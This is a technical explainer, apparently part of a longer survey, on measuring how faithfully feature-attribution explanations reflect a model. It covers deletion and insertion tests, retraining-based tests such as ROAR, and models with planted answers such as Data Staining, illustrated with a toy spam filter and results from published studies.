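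Suppose we select one feature from the spam message. Removing the sender lowers the score by 0.2, while removing "free" does not change it, so the sender has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only the sender lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.3, while keeping only "free" lowers it by 0.2, to 0.7, so "free" has better sufficiency.

The cause is redundancy. Either word is enough to raise the score by 0.6, so removing only one of them changes nothing. Removing the sender lowers the score by 0.2, but the sender alone raises it by only that amount. Both results reverse if we select two features. Removing both words lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the sender and one word lowers it by only 0.2. Keeping the sender and one word preserves the full score, while keeping both words loses 0.2.

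*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) attributes such conflicts to an ambiguity in the explanation. Readers can't tell from a highlight alone whether the prediction depends on the highlighted word or whether the word is enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

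The two measures also conflict on real text. DeYoung and colleagues compared rankings from gradients with rankings from attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. On film reviews, gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention (0.142 against 0.129) but worse sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had better comprehensiveness than a random ordering (0.105 against 0.081) but worse sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

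LIME did best on both measures for the film reviews, at 0.187 and 0.093. On another dataset, of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, its sufficiency was −0.154, meaning that the model was more confident in its answer when it was given only the selected words than when it was given the whole passage.

### Measures that use the sizes of the scores

Some measures also check the sizes of the attributions. They add up the attributions of a group of features and compare the total with the change in the model's output when those features are changed together.

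*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness as a correlation. If φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution of feature i and x<sub>∖S</sub> is the input with the features in S set to a baseline, then

$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

The user fixes the group size m and usually samples groups at random, because there are too many to try them all. The best score is a correlation of 1. Multiplying every attribution by ten wouldn't change the correlation.

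On the spam message, which method has the higher correlation depends on m, the number of features removed together. When m is 1, removing "free", "winner" or the sender lowers the score by 0, 0 or 0.2 respectively. The single-removal attributions are these same numbers, so their correlation with the falls is 1. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so their correlation is −1. When m is 2, removing both words lowers the score by 0.6, and removing either word with the sender lowers it by 0.2. The Shapley values then have a correlation of 1, and the single-removal attributions have a correlation of −1.

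Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also penalises attributions that are too large or too small overall. It is the average squared error when we use the attributions to predict the effect of a change I to the input:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better. The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so the attributions must be per unit of change. We therefore divide each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its baseline, which is 1 in the spam filter. If every non-empty group of features is equally likely to be removed, infidelity is 0.051 for the Shapley values and 0.103 for the single-removal scores.

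The choice of I can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods each minimise infidelity for a particular kind of change. Occlusion gives the best possible attributions when features are removed one at a time, the gradient does when one feature changes very slightly, and Shapley values do for a certain weighting of feature groups. In the spam filter, if we remove one feature at a time, the single-removal scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.06. If we always remove all three features together, the single-removal scores have an infidelity of 0.36 and the Shapley values 0. Infidelity can be used to compare how well methods predict the effect of a given kind of change, but someone still has to decide which changes matter.

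Shanklin and colleagues found the same circularity in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The procedure tells applicants the few factors with the largest Shapley contributions, and this choice always maximises a version of faithfulness correlation with suitably weighted groups of features. The bank could truthfully report that no other list of the same length scores higher, but this follows from the algebra and isn't independent evidence that the reasons are right.

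### Prediction gap

The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, adds noise to features instead of removing them. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, describe the version in OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods. It adds random noise to the k top-ranked features, measures how far the output moves on average, and then averages over k:

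$$\text{PGI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x'_k)-f(x)|\,\bigr],$$

where x′<sub>k</sub> is the input with noise in its top k features. Higher is better. PGI uses only the order, and because of the absolute value, a rise in the output counts as much as a fall. With comprehensiveness, by contrast, a rise counts against the ranking.

Our spam filter has only yes/no features, so the natural equivalent of noise is to reset each selected feature to "yes" or "no" at random. Ranking the sender first now does better than ranking the words first, 0.150 to 0.133. This is because the score falls by 0.6 only if both words become "no", which happens a quarter of the time, while the sender becomes "no" half the time. If we set the selected features to "no" every time, ranking the words first does better, 0.467 to 0.400.

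The table collects the results. Where a measure uses sizes, "words first" stands for the Shapley values and "sender first" for the single-removal scores.

| Measure | Better | Uses | Words first | Sender first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | order | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| Insertion area | higher | order | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| AOPC, all features removed | higher | order | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensiveness, one feature | higher | order | 0 | 0.2 |
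| Sufficiency, one feature | lower | order | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of one | higher | sizes | −1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of two | higher | sizes | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, all groups equally likely | lower | sizes | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| Prediction gap, random yes/no | higher | order | 0.133 | 0.150 |

### What the user has to choose

Most removal measures need a value to put in place of the removed features. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average value, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input as common choices. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and blur for insertion. Blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Restoring pixels onto a plain background adds false evidence, since an oval patch might look like a balloon. Blurring the background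 reduces this problem, but it also raised the insertion scores of every method Petsiuk and colleagues tested. An image with black holes may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. This is the main objection to removal tests, and the next section covers it.

The user also decides how many features to remove per step and when to stop. If we remove two features from the spam message in the first step, we skip the point where sender first is ahead, so the gap between the deletion areas grows from 0.067 to 0.2 in favour of words first. If we stop after one removal, AOPC is 0.1 for sender first and 0 for words first. If we stop after two, it is 0.133 for sender first and 0.2 for words first.

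We also have to choose which class to track. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of several sheep as "cow", apparently because one of the sheep is black. To test an explanation of "cow", we should track the probability of "cow". Deleting the black sheep should lower that probability, and might raise the probability of "sheep". *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of explanations for time series, uses classification accuracy instead of the probability of a class. Accuracy depends on the correct label, so a deletion that corrects a mistake raises the accuracy curve and counts against the ranking, even if the ranking correctly identified the cause of the mistake.

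The result also depends on the summary statistic. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts how often the predicted class changes, averaged over different values of k, and ignores changes in confidence. Suppose the spam filter blocks messages that score above 0.5. The decision changes after two removals if the words are removed first, but only after three if the sender is removed first. The sender's contribution of 0.2 never affects the count.

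The choice between deletion and insertion can favour one style of explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heat maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion, because a spread-out map restores more secondary information early. It recommends deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original, while insertion starts far from it. The pattern may not hold outside photographs, because *TimeREISE* found that noisy, spiky gradient maps were better suited to insertion.

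### Methods built to score well

When researchers compete on a measure, some will look for easy ways to score well. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues gave an early warning of this in 2021 with Fake-CAM, which gets a nearly perfect score on a measure called average drop without explaining anything. Average drop is the percentage of confidence a classifier loses when it is given only the parts of an image that a heat map highlights. Fake-CAM highlights every pixel except the one in the top left corner, so the classifier receives almost the whole image and loses almost no confidence.

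The same trick works on the spam filter. If we select everything except "free", the score stays at 0.9 and sufficiency is a perfect 0. The trick works because neither measure penalizes selecting too much. Deletion and insertion areas are harder to game this way because they test a ranking at every selection size. Fake-CAM gives every pixel but one the same score, so its ranking would probably do no better than a random one.

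*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces Ra-NEM, a method designed to optimise the areas directly. It trains a second neural network to rank the pixels of an image for a fixed classifier. In each training step, the second network scores the pixels and the procedure picks a random number k. The procedure keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels, with some randomness, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The insertion area is an average over all values of k, so training on random values of k approximates training on the area.

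The reported faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blur for insertion and black for deletion. On 1,000 test images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored highest on average:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

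Ra-NEM came first of nine methods on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Training on a measure doesn't guarantee the best score on every image, because the second network predicts a ranking for a new image in one pass, whereas RISE tries out different maskings of that image.

Despite the paper's aim, the training covers only half of the usual measure. Møller and colleagues' formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first, which gives the insertion curve read backwards. They conclude that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 when the replacement values are the same. This isn't true under Petsiuk and colleagues' definition of deletion, which removes the most important features first. In the spam filter, the areas for the words-first ranking add up to 1.2, and the ranking with the best insertion area has the worst deletion area.

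The conflict seems to be mild on photographs. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to black out before the classifier's prediction changed. For ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24.2% with RISE and 31.3% with integrated gradients.

They then tested whether the results depended on the replacement value. On ConvNeXt, using a single replacement for both areas, the scores were:

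| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but Ra-NEM trained on these three replacements, so the table doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one. Møller and colleagues tested this better in a smaller experiment, where they trained separate versions on one replacement each. The version trained only on noise scored 0.465 on the standard measure, which uses black and blur, against 0.468 for the version trained on all three. Ra-NEM evidently doesn't rely on quirks of a particular replacement.

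The insertion curve directly measures which pixels are enough to preserve the classifier's answer, and optimising it is a sensible way to find them. It is only a proxy for which pixels the classifier relied on in the original photograph, because training rewards any ranking that raises the classifier's confidence, whatever the reason. In one example, Ra-NEM highlights the outline of a dog, and Møller and colleagues take this to mean that the outline is central to the classification. But a dog-shaped outline on an empty background might be enough to make a classifier report a dog, even if it relied on fur and eyes in the full photograph. Testing other backgrounds wouldn't settle this, because the outline would probably be enough on those too. Blacking out pixels from the full photograph is a more informative test, since drawing a recognisable outline wouldn't by itself help a method do well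 there.

A high score on the measure a method was built to maximise mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so tests that differ from that measure give better evidence. Gajewski and colleagues ran such tests on a method that ranks features for tree-based models by adding, at each step, the feature that most increases the squared prediction gap. On three datasets about wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's disease, the method beat SHAP on the squared version of PGI in nearly every setting, even when the test used a different amount of noise from that used to build the ranking. When they replaced the top features with random values from the data and measured the model's error, the method beat SHAP on house prices but showed no significant difference on the other two. When they trained new models without the top features, SHAP was better at picking the features that mattered.

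## Unfamiliar inputs: the main objection to removal tests and the repairs

Removal tests assume that a model's score falls because the model has lost evidence it was relying on. But a photograph with greyed-out blocks or a sentence with gaps is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. The classifier ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the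 images was still there, so the first model must have failed largely because it had never seen such images.

This confusion can favour one ranking over another, so it matters for relative faithfulness too. Suppose the training data for the earlier spam filter had no messages with a blank sender field, and the filter gives any such message a score of 0. It behaves as before on real messages. If we remove the sender by leaving the field blank, the deletion area (where lower is better) is 0.15 for the ranking that puts the sender first and 0.55 for the one that puts the words first. This reverses the earlier result, where we replaced the unknown sender with a known one and the words-first ranking did better.

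The replacement value can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Blacking out a black cat's fur removes nothing and may even make the classifier more confident, so a ranking that correctly puts the fur first would score badly on the test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an explanation method and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained a model from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating this five times for each setting. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking scores. They tested 18 explanation methods on three image collections,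 which required 540 altered datasets.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) did no better than a random ordering. SmoothGrad, which averages the results from 15 noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single estimate. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the estimates before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

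*EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that retraining changes the model's parameters, so the test no longer evaluates the explanation on the model it was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem, but argued that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

An experiment in the ROAR paper shows why the objection matters. It fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. It then removed the features in what the paper considers the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until the informative features began to go. The paper presents this as proof that ROAR correctly exposed a bad ranking.

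But replacing a feature can change a linear model's output only if the feature's coefficient isn't zero, so the original model must have been using some of those twelve features. All 16 features contained the same random disturbance, and the model could use the uninformative ones to cancel it out, as with the noise sensor described earlier. The ranking may still have been a good guide to which features the model relied on, even though it was a bad guide to which ones carry information.

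Redundancy causes a similar problem. In the earlier example where "free" and "winner" always appear together, ROAR would rate "free" as unimportant even if the original filter used only that word. Accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, which is partly why Hooker and colleagues measured it at several levels of removal.

The retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an explanation method picks out a bird precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new model can learn to recognise that shape, so the method could score badly because it was precise. In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues proposed ROAD, which replaces the fixed colour with values closer to normal image content, so that the hole is harder to detect.

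*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry heat maps. In an experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed the maps from one method. That method's ROAR result rose to about the level of Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal features to produce naturally smooth maps. Smoothing adds no information about the model. It probably improves the result because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a retrained model can fill in scattered missing pixels more easily than a solid patch.

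### Keeping the top features instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces many of ROAR's surprising results to features with negative scores. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the upright stroke of a 7 also suggests a 1, so it may get a negative score when we explain the prediction "7". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it leaves this stroke in images of 7s but removes it from images of 1s, where it is the main evidence for the correct answer. After the removal, an upright stroke always means 7. A retrained model can learn this rule and reach high accuracy, which ROAR counts against the explanation method.

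A feature can get a negative score even if it raises the model's raw score for a class. The model converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "7" falls if a stroke raises the raw scores of other digits by more.

The problem doesn't arise if the ranking ignores signs, which may be why the squared and variance-based methods did so well in the original ROAR experiments. Cai and colleagues mainly recommend a different correction, which is to remove the lowest-ranked pixels, keep the top ones and retrain. High accuracy is then good. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it barely distinguished between methods, but Cai and colleagues think the comparison was misleading because it mixed signed and unsigned scores. They compared the two tests on three image collections, altering 90% of the pixels, and found these accuracies (in percent):

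| Ranking | MNIST digits, remove top | MNIST digits, keep top | CIFAR10 photos, remove top | CIFAR10 photos, keep top | STL10 photos, remove top | STL10 photos, keep top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Plain gradients | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

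No method beats random when the top pixels are removed (lower is better), but every method matches or beats random when they are kept (higher is better). Integrated gradients goes from worst to best on the digits. It also comes first on both sets of photographs, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR10 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Cai and colleagues also propose a version that freezes all of the original model except its final layer, then briefly trains that layer on the altered images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also partly addresses the objection about testing a different model, because most of the original model stays the same.

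The evidence that the new test is more accurate is limited. Cai and colleagues count it in the test's favour that integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad beat plain gradients, as they expected, but a test is meant to check such expectations. The test also gives integrated gradients an advantage, because it replaces pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses for its scores. Keeping the top pixels doesn't stop the leak through positions either, since the new model can still use the positions of the remaining pixels.

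The test can give results its designers did not expect, however. On Swin-T, a transformer-based image classifier, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did much better. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel out along the straight path that integrated gradients follows. For example, integrated gradients gives both features of the function (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)² a score of zero when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, although changing either input alone would change the output.

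### Filling the gaps with generated content

Zhu and colleagues propose a test called FUD, which tries to repair the damaged images rather than adapt the model to them. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture through many small steps. FUD keeps the top-ranked pixels, fills the rest of the image with noise and runs the diffusion model, restoring the kept pixels to their original values after every step.

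Without a further constraint, the diffusion model might start from a cat's ear and draw the rest of the cat, restoring the evidence the test had just removed. FUD therefore also steers the new content away from the class we are explaining, once the picture is realistic enough for the classifier's response to be meaningful. FUD records the classifier's confidence as it removes more and more of the lowest-ranked pixels. The ranking scores well if confidence stays high.

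Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to measure how much the altered images stood out from real photographs. A score of 1 means the detector separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. For ResNet-50, images from ordinary deletion and insertion tests scored 0.90, those from ROAD 0.71 and those from FUD 0.69. For a vision transformer, the scores were 0.88, 0.76 and 0.65. FUD's images are much harder to detect than the blacked-out images from the ordinary tests, but the detector can still often identify them, and the improvement over ROAD on ResNet-50 is slight.

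The order of the eleven methods changed considerably under FUD. The method with the best insertion area came tenth, and the second-best came ninth. Integrated gradients rose from seventh to third.

Zhu and colleagues defend the new order by arguing that FUD's images are more realistic and its confidence curves smoother. They measure smoothness with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, tau was 0.22 in the ordinary test and 0.69 in FUD. But a faithful ranking doesn't have to produce a steady fall. If the lowest-ranked pixels are evidence against the class, removing them should make the classifier more confident.

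Steering the new content with the classifier's own gradients is also risky, because the filling could contain patterns that lower the classifier's confidence for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. At high levels of removal, the diffusion model generates most of the image, so the result depends increasingly on the generated content. FUD is also slow, taking about four seconds per image in the standard setting.

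### Scaling scores by what a model allows

Another problem affects comparisons between models. AOPC, the average fall in a model's score as we remove features, depends on how the model combines its features as well as on the quality of the ranking. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models that each have four yes/no features. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four features present, both models output 1, and sorting by weight gives a perfect ranking for each. Yet AOPC, averaged over the four removals, is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature.

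Edin and colleagues therefore find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for the same model and input, and rescale the result:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Both linear models now score 1. For the spam message, AOPC can range only from 0.25 to 0.35. The words-first ranking has the maximum AOPC, 0.35, so it scores 1. The sender-first ranking has an AOPC of 0.30, halfway between the two limits, so it scores 0.5.

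These limits vary widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared AOPC between models without correcting for the different limits.

They tested eight explanation methods on twelve language models. Within a single model, the correction barely changed the order of the methods, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the old and new orders. It changed the order of the models much more, with correlations as low as 0.25. Someone choosing an explanation method for one model therefore gains little from the correction.

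It doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either, because the test still replaces words with a placeholder and the limits come from texts altered in the same way. If some combination of placeholders lowers the model's output only because the text is unfamiliar, the search for the highest AOPC may find that combination and raise the limit.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because even ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Edin and colleagues use a shortcut that extends only the most promising partial orders, but a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) still took about ten minutes.

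### Keeping the same amount of text

To avoid abrupt gaps, some tests for language models remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the sufficiency version of the test and an 80% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness version.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give high scores to many words, because more of the text remains. In their test of the language model Llama on film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores came second out of eight on sufficiency, at 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089.

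Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose a method scores three words 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which keeps 42% of them on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which keeps 60% on average and leaves their ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

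With this correction, random scores fell to last place on sufficiency for both language models tested, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but for one of them its lead came entirely from a single dataset.

The correction equalizes the amount of retained text but does not make the text natural. The test removes a word by setting its internal numerical representation to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the result may still differ from anything the model normally receives.

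*ICE* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It compares the effect of altering the highlighted words with the effect of altering random selections of equal size in the same way. If both alterations disrupt the model equally by making the input unfamiliar, any remaining difference should reflect the choice of words. But a ranking that selects a whole phrase leaves one long gap, while a random selection leaves many short ones, and these may not be equally disruptive.

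### A breast MRI case

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much such choices matter for a medical model. Their classifier labels breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They ranked patches of each scan with several explanation methods and removed them in four ways: painting them black, white or the darkest shade in the scan, or using attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans.

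The table gives deletion areas for a random ranking and four of the methods, all of which use gradients. Lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest shade in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
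| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, apparently because the model lost confidence whichever patches were blacked out. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four and used it for their other comparisons.

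The order of the top two methods also depends on the test. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead by 0.001 with black patches, and Grad-CAM was ahead by 0.010 with white ones. With attention masking, they tied on the full deletion curve. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead on the first 30% of removals (0.110 to 0.117), and Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 to 0.621, where higher is better). The confidence intervals overlap in all these comparisons, so the data don't establish that either method is better in any of them.

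A different choice reversed a result by a much wider margin. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, such as "malignant", whereas a map of the transformer's attention weights is the same for every class. This gives Grad-CAM an advantage in the deletion test, which tracks confidence in one class. In the direct comparison, Grad-CAM had an area of 0.336, better than the 0.407 for attention weights from the last layer. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients, its area rose to 0.475. The attention weights then did better, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

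The right comparison depends on the purpose. A radiologist who asks why the model called a scan malignant needs a map for that class, and removing the class information from Grad-CAM would make it less useful. The averaged version is fairer for comparing how well the two approaches find patches that matter to the model in general, although averaging may have damaged Grad-CAM's maps. Nobody knows which patches the model relied on, so we can't use these scans to tell which test is more accurate. We would need a model with planted behaviour to check that.

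## Models with a planted answer

Researchers can build or train a model so that they already know which features it relies on, then check whether an explanation method identifies those features. This gives them the known correct answer that was missing for the breast MRI classifier.

Researchers have three main ways of planting an answer. They can explain a model simple enough to read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. The answer is then certain, but an explanation method may behave differently on the unreadable models people need it for. They can also generate artificial data in which only certain features determine the label, and train an ordinary model on it. An accurate model has probably found those features, though it may have found a substitute. Finally, they can add a rule of their own to real data and train a black-box model to follow it. The model and most of its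 data are then realistic, but researchers need evidence that the model learned the rule.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* distinguishes ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model. Faithfulness concerns the model, so the features used to generate artificial labels are the right answer only if the model uses them too.

### Scoring an explanation against the answer

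If the answer is a set of planted features F, the simplest score is recall, the share of them that appear among the top b features of the ranking:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|F \cap \text{top } b|}{|F|}.$$

If the answer is a complete order, we can use two of the measures that Krishna and colleagues used to compare methods with each other. For n features without ties, where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between feature i's position in the ranking and its true position,

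$$\text{Rank correlation} = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \text{Pairwise rank agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose a simpler spam filter adds 0.4 for "free", 0.3 for "winner", 0.2 for an unknown sender and 0.1 for a link. One explanation swaps the top two features, and another swaps the middle two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking and order five of the six pairs correctly. But recall for the top two features, which ignores their order, is 1 for the first explanation and 0.5 for the second, because the second ranks "winner" third.

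With a planted rule, we usually know which features matter but not their order, so recall is more suitable than the rank measures. Recall is only informative when b is small, because selecting every feature always gives perfect recall.

### Data Staining

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, planted rules in classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Their procedure has five steps:

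1. Pick two words at random from the vocabulary.
2. Find every training review that contains both words and give all of these reviews the same label, whichever was rarer among them.
3. Train a model on the altered reviews.
4. Check that the model agrees with the rule on at least 90% of held-out reviews containing both words. If it doesn't, try again.
5. Explain the model's predictions for test reviews whose label the rule changed, and measure recall of the two words within the top one to five.

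Because the rule uses the rarer label, a model that ignored the rule would give that label to at most about half of these reviews. A model that passes the 90% check has therefore learned something from the relabelling. Average agreement was 95%.

The study used 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, 173,000 reviews of mobile phones from Amazon and 555,317 book reviews from Goodreads. It trained five types of model on each collection: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. Each combination of collection and model type was run with five random seeds, and each seed had a new pair of words and 50 reviews to explain. The study compared LIME, SHAP and greedy removal, which scores words by how much deleting them changes the model's output.

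Greedy removal was usually the best or nearly the best method on the black-box models. LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees, where Ribeiro and colleagues had also found greedy removal weak. The three methods did not differ significantly on logistic regression. SHAP did badly on boosted trees, perhaps because Sippy and colleagues used the general-purpose version rather than the one designed for trees.

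They were surprised that greedy removal succeeded, because it ignores interactions between words and the planted rule depends on one. But the rule needs both words, so deleting either should undo it, and both should get high scores. If either word had been enough on its own, as in the original spam filter, deleting one would have changed nothing and greedy removal might have missed both. Another method could easily have done best in an experiment with "either word" rules.

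### Are the scores safe for comparing methods?

Data Staining can underrate a faithful method when words are correlated. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, and the planted rule uses only "Hong". The model can follow the rule perfectly by using "Kong" instead, but a method that correctly identifies "Kong" gets no credit. Sippy and colleagues therefore advise against treating recall as an absolute measure of faithfulness. They think it is still safe for comparing methods, because correlated words penalise all methods equally on average, and repeating the experiment averages out chance differences.

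They imagine two methods that each pick the planted word or its twin at random. In one run, the first method has a 1 in 4 chance of looking wrong while the second looks right. The chance that this happens in all n runs is 1/4<sup>n</sup>, which quickly approaches zero as n grows.

That formula is too optimistic, because a method can have the lower average without losing every run. After five runs, the chance of five straight losses is 0.1%, but the chance that the first method has the lower average is 38%, even though the two are equally good. Luck typically produces a gap of about 0.3 in average recall after five runs, and it takes about 500 runs to reduce this to 0.03. Luck affected the real experiments less, since no two words in the three collections had a correlation above 0.62.

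Repetition also can't remove a bias that affects one method more than another. Suppose the model always uses "Hong", whether we plant "Hong" or "Kong". We plant each word half the time and look at the top two places of each ranking. Method A ranks "Hong" first and an unrelated word second, so its average recall is 0.5. Method B splits the credit between "Hong" and "Kong", so its recall is always 1. Method B scores higher because it credits a word the model never uses, and more runs wouldn't change that.

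Some real methods behave like method B. In the diabetes example earlier, the version of the Shapley value that accounts for correlations gave non-zero scores to seven features the model didn't use. The argument for relative scores therefore also depends on the assumption that the methods treat correlated features in the same way. This is more plausible for the three methods in the experiment, which all delete or replace words regardless of which words usually occur together.

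### Models that people can read

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models whose output is a sum of separate parts:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where D<sub>j</sub> is the set of features that part j depends on. However complicated a part is, its value is its true contribution to the output. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, and on additive models trained on four real datasets.

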